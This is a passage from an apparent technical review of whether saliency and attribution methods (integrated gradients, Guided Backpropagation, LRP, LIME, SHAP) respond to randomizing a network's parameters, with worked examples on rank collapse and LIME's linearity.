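Whether the copy is a defect depends partly on whether black is a sensible baseline. Under the definition of integrated gradients, a pixel that equals the baseline cannot have contributed to the change from the baseline, so its attribution of zero is correct. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues accepted this for MNIST, where black means no stroke, but saw no reason to treat black differently from grey or white in a photograph. The reviewer considered this the main reason to avoid methods that multiply by the input,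 and saw the insensitivity to model parameters as only a side effect.

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to remove the copy of the input from the map while still multiplying the gradient by the input. They compute a gradient-times-input map for every class and compare the scores at each pixel. In the chosen class's map, they keep a positive score only if no other class has a higher one at that pixel, and a negative score only if no other class has a lower one. They set all other scores to zero. With random gradients and k classes, a pixel keeps its score with a probability of about 1/k, so the map for a randomized network is almost blank. On VGG-19, an image network trained on ImageNet, the map nearly vanished when they re-initialized any single layer.

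Competition between classes removes the misleading picture, but it also makes the randomization test very easy to pass. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so competition would blank out nearly any set of unrelated scores. It is harder to establish that the pixels it keeps are the right ones. Gupta and Arora argue on theoretical grounds that competition preserves a significant part of the original scores in a trained network, because the gradient for the predicted class is correlated with the input.

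### Guided Backpropagation

The note does not explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps stay the same. The method's rule has no baseline and does not multiply the result by the input, so the shared zeros and the shared factor cannot be the cause. Ignoring the signs is not the cause either, because Sixt and colleagues drew their maps in red and blue, which would have revealed a change of sign, and saw none when they randomized the last layer.

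*Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) offers similar evidence. It reports the test on 1,000 ImageNet images, with rank correlations computed both with and without absolute values. RectGrad, a stricter variant of Guided Backpropagation, behaved much like the original and failed. A recent survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), still lists the failure of Guided Backpropagation as part of the 2018 work's most-discussed finding.

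### What rescaling hides

To draw a map, a program converts the scores to brightness values. Sundararajan and Taly set the lowest score in each map to 0 and the highest to 255. Two pixels with scores of 6 and −4 then look exactly like two pixels with scores of 0.006 and −0.004.

For integrated gradients, this hides a real difference between the networks. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x̄), the change in the class score from the baseline to the image. As Sundararajan and Taly randomized the network, its score for the original digit fell and the sum of the attributions approached zero. The pictures stayed as bright as before, although there was hardly any output left to explain. They printed the sum below each picture, an easy way to restore some of the lost information.

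Adebayo and colleagues scaled their maps to the range from −1 to 1. They acknowledged that a picture usually cannot show the total, but argued that this would not affect how people perceive the maps. That is probably true, and it is also why the rescaling matters, because viewers cannot tell from the map that the total is missing.

The sum is not a reliable warning sign, though, because how far it shrinks depends on the size of the random parameters, which were very small in the 2018 experiments. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 100 also multiplies every score by 100. A random network with larger weights could therefore produce a large sum despite having learned nothing.

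Multiplying or dividing a map by a positive number can also change its SSIM with another map, because the constants in the SSIM formula stay fixed, but it leaves their rank correlation unchanged. Binder and colleagues object to dividing by the largest absolute score, since a single extreme pixel can set the scale for the whole map. They divide by the root mean square of the scores instead, and note that scaling a map for viewing and scaling it for numerical comparison are different goals.

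Even a linear scale can leave most of an attribution map invisible. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, explained a network's classification of a photograph of a fireboat. The ordinary picture looked much like one that showed only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. Capping the scores at the 99th percentile made much more of the map visible but hid the differences among the top 1%. Two maps may therefore look more or less alike depending on where the program sets the cap.

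### Do signs help the viewer?

Sundararajan and Taly proposed showing positive and negative scores in separate colour channels. In their pictures, parts of a figure 8 switched from positive to negative as the network became random. The map for the trained network highlighted whole strokes, while maps for the randomized networks looked disjointed. The researchers judged these few examples themselves and wrote that more work was needed on how viewers interpret the difference.

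*A matter of attitude* (2023) makes a similar proposal for gradient maps. It argues that absolute values discard useful information, but that mixing positive and negative gradients in one image without distinguishing them can be confusing. It recommends two separate maps.

The input is still visible when the maps are in colour. Gupta and Arora drew gradient-times-input maps of a handwritten 3 in red and blue, one for each of several classes. The colours were informative, since the map for "7" was red where one would expect the strokes of a 7. But the 3 was clearly visible in every map, including those for the wrong classes.

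Sundararajan and colleagues warned in their 2019 paper that the maps of two very different networks can look similar if the signs of the scores are removed. But they also noticed that in photographs, negative scores often lie right next to positive ones, on the other side of the same edge. Because the negative scores add clutter, the paper recommends showing experts both kinds at first and hiding the negative ones if they prove mostly redundant. If a randomized network only swaps the positive and negative colours along a thin edge, a viewer may well see the same edge in both maps.

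Judging similarity by eye has remained common. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says of the pictures from the cascading randomization that, for integrated gradients, the "attributions change only slightly". This is a fair description of the shapes, but the signs of the attributions change more than that.

User studies have mostly varied features of the display other than sign. In a 2019 study by Sundararajan and colleagues, five ophthalmologists compared capped scores and outlines. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review, describes two studies that changed how maps were drawn. In one, people were more accurate with fine-grained maps than with coarse ones; in the other, it made no difference whether the map appeared as a heat map or as a blur. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) compared masks, contours and heat maps.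 None of these comparisons tests whether seeing the signs helps people tell a trained network from a random one.

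## Why do some methods ignore the parameters?

Guided Backpropagation returns nearly the same map when the top layers of a network are random. The cause lies in the backward pass, not in black pixels or missing signs. The top layers can affect the map only through the signal that travels down from them, so a rule that alters this signal may erase their contribution. A proof shows that this happens for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and related methods. For Guided Backpropagation, a theorem about random networks explains why the map looks like the input photograph.

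### Rank collapse

Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and a common form of LRP share one backward rule, the z⁺ rule. It starts with the class score at the output and divides it up, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the input. Each unit's share goes to the inputs that raised the unit's value, in proportion to how much each one raised it. Inputs that lowered the value get nothing. If hⱼ is the value of input j, wᵢⱼ is its weight into unit i, and Rᵢ is the share at unit i, then input j gets

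Rⱼ = Σᵢ ( [wᵢⱼhⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [wᵢₖhₖ]⁺ ) Rᵢ

where [ ]⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. The fractions for each layer form a matrix Z, so the whole explanation is a product of matrices:

E(f, x) = Z₁ Z₂ … Zₘ v

Z₁ belongs to the layer nearest the input, and v holds the score of the chosen class, with zeros for the other classes. None of these matrices has a negative entry.

For example, suppose every layer has the matrix A, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The table gives the first three powers of A and, for each, the cosine of the angle between its rows, which is 1 when the rows point in the same direction.

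| Product | Rows | Cosine between the rows |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.8 |
| A² | (5, 4) and (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| A³ | (14, 13) and (13, 14) | 0.997 |

Suppose the top layer of the network puts all its weight on the first unit, so that v = (1, 0). Three layers further down, the scores are (14, 13). If the top layer puts all its weight on the second unit instead, the scores are (13, 14). Swapping the top layer's weights barely changes the map.

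Sixt and colleagues proved that this happens in general. As the number of non-negative matrices grows, their product approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form cdᵀ for two fixed vectors c and d. Multiplying it by any v gives c times the number dᵀv. The map then always has the shape c, so the top layers can change only its scale and sign. Rescaling the map for display removes the differences in scale.

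Geometrically, the proof starts with the cone spanned by the columns of the first matrix. Each further matrix replaces these columns with positive mixtures of themselves, which lie inside the cone, so the cone narrows towards a single line. The theorem applies only if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles.

Negative entries can keep the rows from lining up. Let B have the rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Then AB has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the two choices of v remain as different as they were. But negative entries do not always prevent the problem. The rows of B² are (5, −4) and (−4, 5), which point in nearly opposite directions and so lie almost on one line.

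Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of the collapse matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated the collapse using random non-negative matrices with the same dimensions as VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns agreed to within the precision of the computer's arithmetic. Setting half the entries to zero slowed the collapse only slightly.

They also measured the collapse in trained networks. They placed two unrelated random signals at a high layer, propagated both backward with the same rule, and computed the cosine between them at each layer below. For most modified backpropagation methods, the cosine rose to at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, another standard image network. Even in a network with only six layers, the median cosine for the z⁺ rule was above 0.999999.

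The strength of the evidence differs between methods. In the table, α and β are the weights that LRP gives to positive and negative contributions. LRP-z is the basic version, which does not separate positive from negative contributions. The backward rules of PatternNet and PatternAttribution use directions estimated from the data.

| Methods | Does the signal collapse? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation, LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 | Yes | Proof |
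| PatternNet | Yes | Partial argument and measurement |
| PatternAttribution, LRP with α = 2 and β = 1 | Yes | Measurement |
| LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 | Less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 | Measurement |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Yes | Measurement; the proof does not apply |
| DeepLIFT, LRP-z | No | Measurement |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP | No | Argument from how the methods work |

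LIME and SHAP do not send a signal back through the network, so they avoid one of the reasons that methods ignore the parameters. This does not show that their scores are right.

DeepLIFT is a useful check on the theory. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight turns a positive contribution into a negative one and vice versa. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, the positive and negative contributions formed two separate chains, and DeepLIFT collapsed too.

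In a convolutional network, the top layers may change more than the overall scale, because they may still make one region of the map brighter than another. Convolutions connect nearby positions, so the collapse happens first at each position and spreads across the image more slowly. The cosines above compare the signals position by position, so they don't measure differences in scale between regions. Sixt and colleagues saw this regional effect with a mixed version of LRP that uses LRP-z in the final dense layers and the collapsing rule in the convolutions. On VGG-16, randomization mostly changed the brightness of whole regions in its maps, not the details they highlighted.

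The collapse also makes a map insensitive to the class. When Sixt and colleagues explained a randomly chosen class instead of the correct one, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the collapsing methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The researchers suggest that few people noticed because the usual test images contain only one kind of object, so nobody expects a map for another class to look different.

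New methods can also be insensitive to the parameters. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP, which propagates relevance through non-negative weight matrices. When the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized, the resulting maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. The paper attributes this to exploding gradients, which outweigh any change in the final layers. But growth in magnitude alone would not preserve the order of the scores, since the new top layers could still reorder them. Rank collapse would preserve the order, so it is probably at least part of the cause.

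### Guided Backpropagation recovers the image

Rank collapse explains why a map keeps its shape but not why that shape resembles the photograph. It also does not cover Guided Backpropagation, whose rule blocks some signals depending on their sign and so is not a fixed matrix. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) developed a different explanation for Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. DeconvNet is an older method that uses half of Guided Backpropagation's rule. It passes on a signal R whenever R > 0, whether or not the unit was active on the forward pass.

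They analysed a network with one convolutional layer of N filters, a ReLU, and one fully connected layer that produces the class scores. All weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0. If N is large, the Guided Backpropagation map for any class is approximately the input image, while the plain gradient and DeconvNet both give approximately random noise.

To see why, take one small patch y of the image. The gradient at that patch is a sum over the filters wᵢ that respond to it:

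Σᵢ Vᵢ wᵢ, over all filters with wᵢ · y > 0

where Vᵢ is the weight that connects filter i, at that position, to the class score. The ReLU silences every filter that points away from y. The remaining filters are scattered evenly around y, so in a plain average their sideways parts cancel and the result points along y. If c is the standard deviation of the weights, then

average of wᵢ, with silenced filters counted as 0 = (c/√(2π)) · y/‖y‖

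In the ordinary gradient, Vᵢ is negative as often as it is positive, so even the component along y cancels and only noise remains. Guided Backpropagation drops the filters with a negative Vᵢ. The remaining filters all point roughly in the direction of y, so the patch reappears. DeconvNet also includes the filters that point away from y, so the average is zero again.

An example with eight filters shows the effect. The patch is y = (1, 0), and the filters have length 1 and point in eight directions 45° apart. Four of them respond, at 22.5°, −22.5°, 67.5° and −67.5° from the patch, with weights +1, −1, −1 and +1 respectively. The gradient is then (0, −1.08), at right angles to the patch. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the filters at 22.5° and −67.5°, whose sum is (1.31, −0.54). This sum points 22.5° away from the patch, and the angle shrinks with more filters.

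The theorem's proof assumes that all patches have about the same length ‖y‖ and ignores the image border. Because the formula divides each patch by its length, dark regions of a real photograph would appear brighter than they are but keep their shapes. The number of filters needed is manageable, since Nie and colleagues estimate that at most about a thousand bring the error below 0.1 for colour patches of 3 by 3 pixels.

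But the patches must be small. In a fully connected network, every hidden unit receives the whole image, so the "patch" has 150,528 numbers for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. With 4,096 hidden units, Guided Backpropagation produced only noise. Even after Nie and colleagues shrank the image to 64 by 64 pixels and raised the number of units to 70,000, the picture was worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

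DeconvNet recovers the image once the network has a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. That value usually belongs to an active filter, so pooling largely replaces the missing ReLU check. The exceptions may explain the odd textures in DeconvNet's maps.

Nie and colleagues used further approximations to extend the argument to deeper random networks, and the result matched what they saw in VGG-16. Training breaks the assumptions, because learned filters no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so smooth patches activate little and drop out of the map, and later layers filter out more. They therefore call the result for trained networks "partial recovery". Their argument for this case is less rigorous. They observed that the weights into two units of VGG-16's first dense layer had similar distributions, and inferred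 that signals from those units produce nearly the same map.

Experiments by Nie and colleagues support this conclusion. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the gradient maps for two randomly chosen classes differed much more than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. They also altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

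### One theory for both groups of methods

The z⁺ rule and Guided Backpropagation produce similar maps, but the proofs for them have little in common. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for both. When computing the gradient, both rules discard terms that would pull the result away from the layer's own activations. Zheng and colleagues call any rule with this property a negative filtering rule, and show that Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, deep Taylor decomposition and the collapsing form of LRP all have it.

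For one hidden layer with many random filters, they prove that every such rule approximately returns the input. The result holds whenever the distribution of the weights favours no direction. For deeper networks, they assume that the filters have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. They show that a backward signal that matches a layer's activations then produces a better match in the layer below than a random signal does. Random filters in a wide layer nearly meet these conditions. The filters of the trained VGG-16 overlap more and vary more in length, and its maps resemble the input less.

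Their experiments on VGG-16 partly separate this theory from the earlier ones. Weights spread evenly over a ring, which are not normally distributed but favour no direction, gave maps as close to the input as normal weights did, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 gave maps that were significantly less close. The experiments also tested Binder and colleagues' idea that the maps stay stable because large activations survive when only the upper layers are random. In the higher layers, the smallest tenth of the nonzero activations gave nearly the same map as the largest tenth.

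In a less decisive experiment, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers instead of randomizing them. They kept 0.25% of the inputs to the linear layer and only the first row and column of each convolutional filter. The maps lost much of their content. They count this as evidence against rank collapse, which they take to predict that no change in the top layers can matter. But deleting most of a matrix tends to produce the columns of zeros that Sixt and colleagues' theorem excludes. It can also cut off whole regions of the image, which would darken those regions even if the signal had collapsed at each position. The experiment does show that a method can be insensitive to randomization but still sensitive to other changes.

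Zheng and colleagues conclude that these maps show the input information a network uses, not scores for its parts. This reasonably describes what the lower layers let through, though they let through the same information for every class.

### The gradient of a single convolution

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues worked out a case in which even the plain gradient draws edges. The network applies one filter w of 3 by 3 weights to a grey image, passes the result through a ReLU, and adds everything up:

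f(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ), with (w∗x)ᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ wₖₗ xᵢ₋ₖ,ⱼ₋ₗ

The indices k and l each run over −1, 0 and 1. Let aᵢⱼ be 1 if the ReLU at position (i, j) is active and 0 if it is not. The pixel at (i, j) contributes to nine outputs, the one at (i + k, j + l) with weight wₖₗ, and only the active ones pass the change on. Away from the border, the gradient is therefore

∂f/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖₗ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ wₖₗ

In this formula, the gradient depends only on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are on, not on the pixel's brightness, so the map can contain at most 2⁹ = 512 different values. Where the image is flat, the nine ReLUs are all on or all off, and the gradient is the same in every flat region, whether light or dark grey. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient takes other values.

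A row of eight pixels with a three-weight filter shows the same thing. The table lists the weights in the order w₋₁, w₀, w₁, and the row is assumed to continue unchanged at both ends.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient, filter (−2, 1, 2) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, filter (1, −2, 2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

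The two filters produce different gradient values at the edge, but in the same place. The gradient is 1 in the flat parts on both sides, although one side is five times as bright. A filter with only positive weights shows no edges on any image without black areas, because every ReLU stays active and the gradient is the same everywhere. Some other filters mark an edge only if it is sharp enough to switch a ReLU. But nine random weights rarely all have the same sign, so most random filters will mark strong edges.

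The example is of limited use for explaining the gradient method. Because the network adds up its ReLUs, the signal passed back to each of them is always 1. Guided Backpropagation therefore has no negative signals to block and gives the same map as the gradient. Classification networks have both positive and negative weights above the filters. Nie and colleagues showed that, with many random filters, those weights turn the gradient into noise. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that "perhaps" a similar principle applies to stacked convolutional layers.

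### What an untrained network already contains

Small filters repeated across the whole image impose structure before training. Adebayo and colleagues call this the architecture's role as a prior, and they cite as evidence how well classifiers do on features from untrained networks.

A more direct test is whether an untrained network can find the object in a photograph. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, added up all the feature maps in the last layer of a network and treated the positions with above-average totals as the object. A predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. They compared this method with CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps by the final layer's parameters for one class. The table gives the percentage of correct boxes on ImageNet.

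| Network and method | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, sum of feature maps | 51.9 | 48.2 |
| ViT-Base, sum of feature maps | 50.9 | 40.5 |
| ResNet-50, CAM | 52.9 | 33.8 |

ViT-Base, a transformer rather than a convolutional network, loses more without training. The drop for CAM is consistent with Grad-CAM's sensitivity to the parameters, since both methods need meaningful class weights to combine the feature maps. The figures for random networks overstate their performance, because many of these photographs show one large object and a box around the entire picture would often be correct.

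Cao and Wu suspect that backgrounds have less texture than objects, so ReLUs switch off more often there. Replacing the ReLUs with sigmoid functions lowered the random network's accuracy to 45.5%, and removing layers also lowered it. However, softplus, a smooth function that never outputs exactly zero, gave 51.0%, so switched-off units cannot be the whole explanation.

*Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) measured how much each convolutional layer preserves by trying to reconstruct the layer's input from its output. Excluding layers that look at one position at a time, the first layer with trained weights preserved nearly all of the variance in its input, while the last preserved only 10% to 40% in seven of the nine networks studied. The main predictor was how far a layer has to compress its input, which depends on the layer's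 width and on how varied the input is. The difference between trained and random weights varied across architectures, so the architecture explains much but not all of what a layer keeps.

Some experiments also use networks that are described as fully randomized but keep some trained parameters. *Playing the network backward* (2026) re-initializes all convolutional and linear layers but keeps the trained values of the normalization layers and, in its transformer, of several other components. Any similarity that remains in such a test may come partly from these trained values.

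### Do low-level features dominate explanations?

The workshop paper conjectured that explanations depend almost entirely on the lower layers, and that the architecture largely fixes what those layers compute. For the z⁺ rule, rank collapse comes close to proving the first claim, because the explanation's shape c comes from the matrices nearest the input, and the upper layers' parameters affect the explanation only through the number dᵀv.

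The first half also holds for Guided Backpropagation. Nie and colleagues loaded VGG-16's trained weights from the bottom up and left the remaining layers random. The map changed as they added trained convolutional layers, but once they reached the last convolutional block, loading trained weights into the layers above made almost no difference. Others have since run re-initialization experiments on VGG-16 with consistent results.

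The conjecture does not hold for local explanations in general. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that the gradient is sensitive to the upper layers, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* extends this finding to related methods. Without multiplication by the input, every method it tested that does not modify the backward pass, including DeepLIFT, was sensitive to randomization.

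The second half of the conjecture is only partly right even for Guided Backpropagation. In a completely random VGG-16, the method reproduces every fine detail of the photograph, including the background, whereas in the trained network much of the background disappears. When Nie and colleagues randomized single layers of the trained network, a random first layer blurred the map, a random middle layer brought back much of the background, and a random layer in the last convolutional block left the map clean.

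## Does LIME itself ignore the parameters?

LIME does not backpropagate through the network, so it avoids rank collapse, but it could still be insensitive to the parameters for another reason. Its formula shows where the parameters enter, and a few experiments since 2018 have tested LIME or closely related methods.

### How LIME explains an image

To explain one image, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues goes through five steps:

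1. Divide the image into d segments, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Draw n random masks. A mask is a list of d ones and zeros, where 1 keeps a segment and 0 replaces it with a plain colour.
3. Apply each mask to the image, run the model on the result and record the score of the chosen class. Call these outputs y₁, …, yₙ.
4. Give each altered image a weight π, which is higher the more of the original it keeps.
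5. Fit a linear model that predicts the outputs from the masks. Its coefficients, one per segment, are the explanation.

The 2016 paper and the software differ in some details. Ribeiro and colleagues grey out the missing segments, and they choose at random how many segments to keep, so some of the altered images are almost complete. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, analysed the software's default settings. The software draws 1,000 masks, keeps each segment with probability ½ and fills a missing segment with its own average colour. If s of the d segments are missing, the weight is

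π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / (2 × 0.25²))

This gives a weight of 0.98 when a tenth of the segments are missing, 0.50 when half are missing and 0.02 when nine tenths are missing. In practice, the weights make little difference because, with 50 segments, 99.7% of random masks remove between 15 and 35 of them, and almost none remove only five. A "local" explanation from LIME therefore mostly describes how the model responds to images with about half their segments missing.

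The fit in step 5 is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large coefficients. It chooses the β that minimizes

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

where zᵢ is the i-th mask with an extra 1 for the intercept, and λ is 1 by default. If the rows of Z are the masks and W has the weights on its diagonal, the solution is

β = (ZᵀWZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀW y

With 1,000 queries, the penalty shrinks the coefficients by only about 1%.

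These queries take time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of an Inception network. At that speed, explaining 200 photographs for a trained network and again at each of 17 stages of randomization would take about 25 days.

### Where the parameters enter

In the ridge solution, everything in front of y depends only on the masks, the weights and λ. If we call that part M, then

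β = My

The model's parameters do not appear in M. They can change the explanation only by changing the outputs y, and the explanation is linear in y. As Garreau and Mardaoui point out, LIME's explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, apart from sampling noise and a small error from the penalty. The original algorithm first uses the outputs to select K segments and then fits only those, so it is linear only as long as the selection stays the same. In both versions, the parameters affect the explanation only through the outputs.

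When all masks have equal weight and there is no penalty, the score of a segment is the average output with the segment shown minus the average output with it hidden. Garreau and Mardaoui derive an equivalent formula as a limiting case. Suppose an image has two segments, and we query a trained and an untrained model on all four possible masks:

| Segments shown | Mask | Trained model | Untrained model |
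|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 00 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Only segment 2 | 01 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Only segment 1 | 10 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Both | 11 | 0.9 | 0.51 |

For the trained model, segment 1 gets (0.7 + 0.9)/2 − (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.65, and segment 2 gets (0.2 + 0.9)/2 − (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.15. The same calculation for the untrained model gives −0.01 and 0.02. The explanations differ because the models' outputs differ. The untrained model's scores must also be small, because no score can exceed the difference between the model's highest and lowest outputs, which is 0.03 for this model.

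A picture may hide how small these coefficients are. If a program divides each map by its largest absolute score, segment 2 appears at full strength in the untrained model's map. LIME's usual display has a similar effect because it highlights the segments with the highest positive coefficients, typically five, however small those coefficients are. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest reporting how well the linear model matches the outputs, but that wouldn't reveal the problem here, because the linear model matches the untrained model's outputs perfectly.

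Linearity also shows what happens when only the last layer is random. A raw class score is a weighted sum of the features hₖ that the layers below compute, plus a constant. The LIME explanation is therefore the same weighted sum of the explanations of those features:

β(f) = Σₖ vₖ β(hₖ)

where the vₖ are the last layer's weights for the class. New random weights combine the same ingredients in a new way, with signs that have nothing to do with the old ones. Under the z⁺ rule, by contrast, the top layers could change only the scale and sign of the whole map. But LIME's maps may still share something after the last layer changes. A segment that affects none of the features scores zero whatever the weights are, and one that affects many of them will usually have a large positive or negative score. As with integrated gradients, a comparison of absolute values could therefore show more similarity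 than one that keeps the signs.

### SHAP and integrated gradients

SHAP can also work from outputs alone. Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, write the Shapley value of part i as

φᵢ = Σ_C |C|! (d − |C| − 1)!/d! × [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)]

where C runs over all sets of the other parts, and f(C) is the output when only the parts in C are visible. The factors in front of the bracket depend only on how many parts there are, so the parameters again matter only through the outputs. In the two-segment example, the trained model's Shapley values are 0.65 and 0.15, the same as its LIME scores. With more parts, the two methods can disagree because they weight the masks differently.

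The exact SHAP formula needs 2ᵈ queries, so programs approximate it, and some of them use the model's internals instead of treating it as a black box. Teneggi and colleagues note that one popular version of SHAP extends integrated gradients and another builds on DeepLIFT. A randomization result for Kernel SHAP, which only queries the model, may not apply to these versions.

LIME has a connection to integrated gradients too. For a linear model with weights w, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the score of segment j approaches

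βⱼ = Σᵤ wᵤ (xᵤ − x̄ᵤ), summed over the pixels u in the segment

where x̄ is the replacement image. This is the sum of the segment's integrated gradients with x̄ as the baseline. For other models the match is only approximate. The researchers compared the five top-scoring segments from each method using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of segments that the two lists share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, but only 0.35 for Inception v3 on ImageNet photographs. Random choices would give about 0.05.

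LIME therefore shares a weakness of integrated gradients. If a segment already has the replacement colour, masking it changes nothing, and it scores about zero whatever the parameters are. Garreau and Mardaoui demonstrated this with a linear model of an MNIST digit. The model's largest weights were in the lower right corner, but LIME gave a segment there a score of zero because both the segment and its replacement were entirely black. With the default replacement, the same would happen to a patch of evenly blue sky, even if the model relied on the blue. Such segments are probably common, because segmentation algorithms group neighbouring pixels of similar colour.

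### Tests on randomized networks

The clearest direct test is in *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020), which introduced audioLIME. This method uses instruments instead of image segments. A program separates a recording into tracks such as drums, bass, guitar and piano, and each mask mixes some of the tracks back together. The researchers trained networks to tell guitar from piano on recordings in which drums always accompanied the guitar and never the piano. When they moved the drums to the piano recordings, accuracy fell from above 99% to below 13%. On these altered recordings, audioLIME gave the drums the highest score for more than 99% of the "guitar" predictions, so it detected the spurious correlation.

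Haunschmid and colleagues then applied audioLIME to ten untrained networks, using one two-second snippet from each test song. The drums no longer dominated, and which instrument ranked highest appeared to be random. With four to six tracks, there are only 16 to 64 possible masks, and they could use every one, so sampling noise cannot explain this result. The explanations therefore depended on what the network had learned.

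The test covers only one architecture and a handful of components, and it compares trained networks only with completely untrained ones. Haunschmid and colleagues also point out that a single explanation would have revealed little, since LIME always returns some set of weights, and these may look reasonable for any classifier. Their conclusion that audioLIME does not create deceptive explanations goes too far, because someone who saw only one explanation from an untrained network would still find an instrument at the top of the list.

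*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) ran the cascading randomization on VGG-16 with 200 ImageNet images and many more methods than the 2018 papers, which had the same lead author. It used 50 segments and 1,000 queries for LIME, because LIME was less stable with 25 segments or fewer. The methods whose explanations stayed the same when the upper layers changed were modified backpropagation methods. An appendix lists LIME and SHAP among the methods that did better than others. This contradicts the idea that the 2018 finding extends to LIME, although the paper shows its results as curves and gives no numbers for LIME in this test.

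The appendix treats LIME as an approximation of the gradient and so groups it with the plain gradient. Garreau and Mardaoui's later analysis suggests that LIME belongs with integrated gradients and gradient times input, whose apparent sensitivity to the parameters depends on the similarity measure used to compare the maps. Any claim that LIME did "better" should therefore specify that measure.

Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, randomized only the last layer of a network and reported the rank correlation between the explanations before and after. They tested SHAP and leave-one-out, but not LIME. Leave-one-out replaces one part of the input at a time and records how much the output drops.

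| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.11 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.17 |
| Gradient | 0.30 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.30 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.49 |

SHAP changed the most of these methods and leave-one-out the least, so relying on outputs does not guarantee a low correlation. The difference may be partly because leave-one-out uses the same queries every time and gives exactly zero to every part that already equals the replacement value. SHAP estimates its scores from a random sample of masks, and Hsieh and colleagues remark that its ImageNet maps look noisy. Noise would lower its correlation even if the network had not changed.

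### A test of how much explanations vary

In *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty*, Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) adapted the randomization tests to the spread of explanation scores for the same input across many slightly different versions of a model. They expect the spread to grow as they randomize more layers, starting with those nearest the input, and to be larger for a model trained on shuffled labels.

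They tested LIME only on a small network that predicts California house prices from eight features. They produced the versions in four ways: training several networks separately (an ensemble), randomly switching off units (Dropout), randomly switching off connections (DropConnect), and drawing the weights from a learned distribution (Flipout).

| How the versions arise | Spread grows with randomized weights | Spread is larger with shuffled labels |
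|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Yes | Yes |
| Dropout | No | Yes |
| DropConnect | No | No |
| Flipout | No | Yes |

Even the ensemble's result on randomized weights was a lenient pass, because the spread rose and then stayed level instead of growing further.

The failures do not show that LIME ignores the parameters. If randomization makes a network's outputs nearly constant, every version gets scores close to zero because β = My, so the spread shrinks. With Flipout, the spread shrank as Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye randomized more layers. They count this as a failure, but a smaller spread is still a response to the parameters. Guided Backpropagation, however, passed the weight test on the same data with both Dropout and ensembles. The test therefore does not reliably show which methods depend on a network's upper layers.

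### Explanations from models trained on other data

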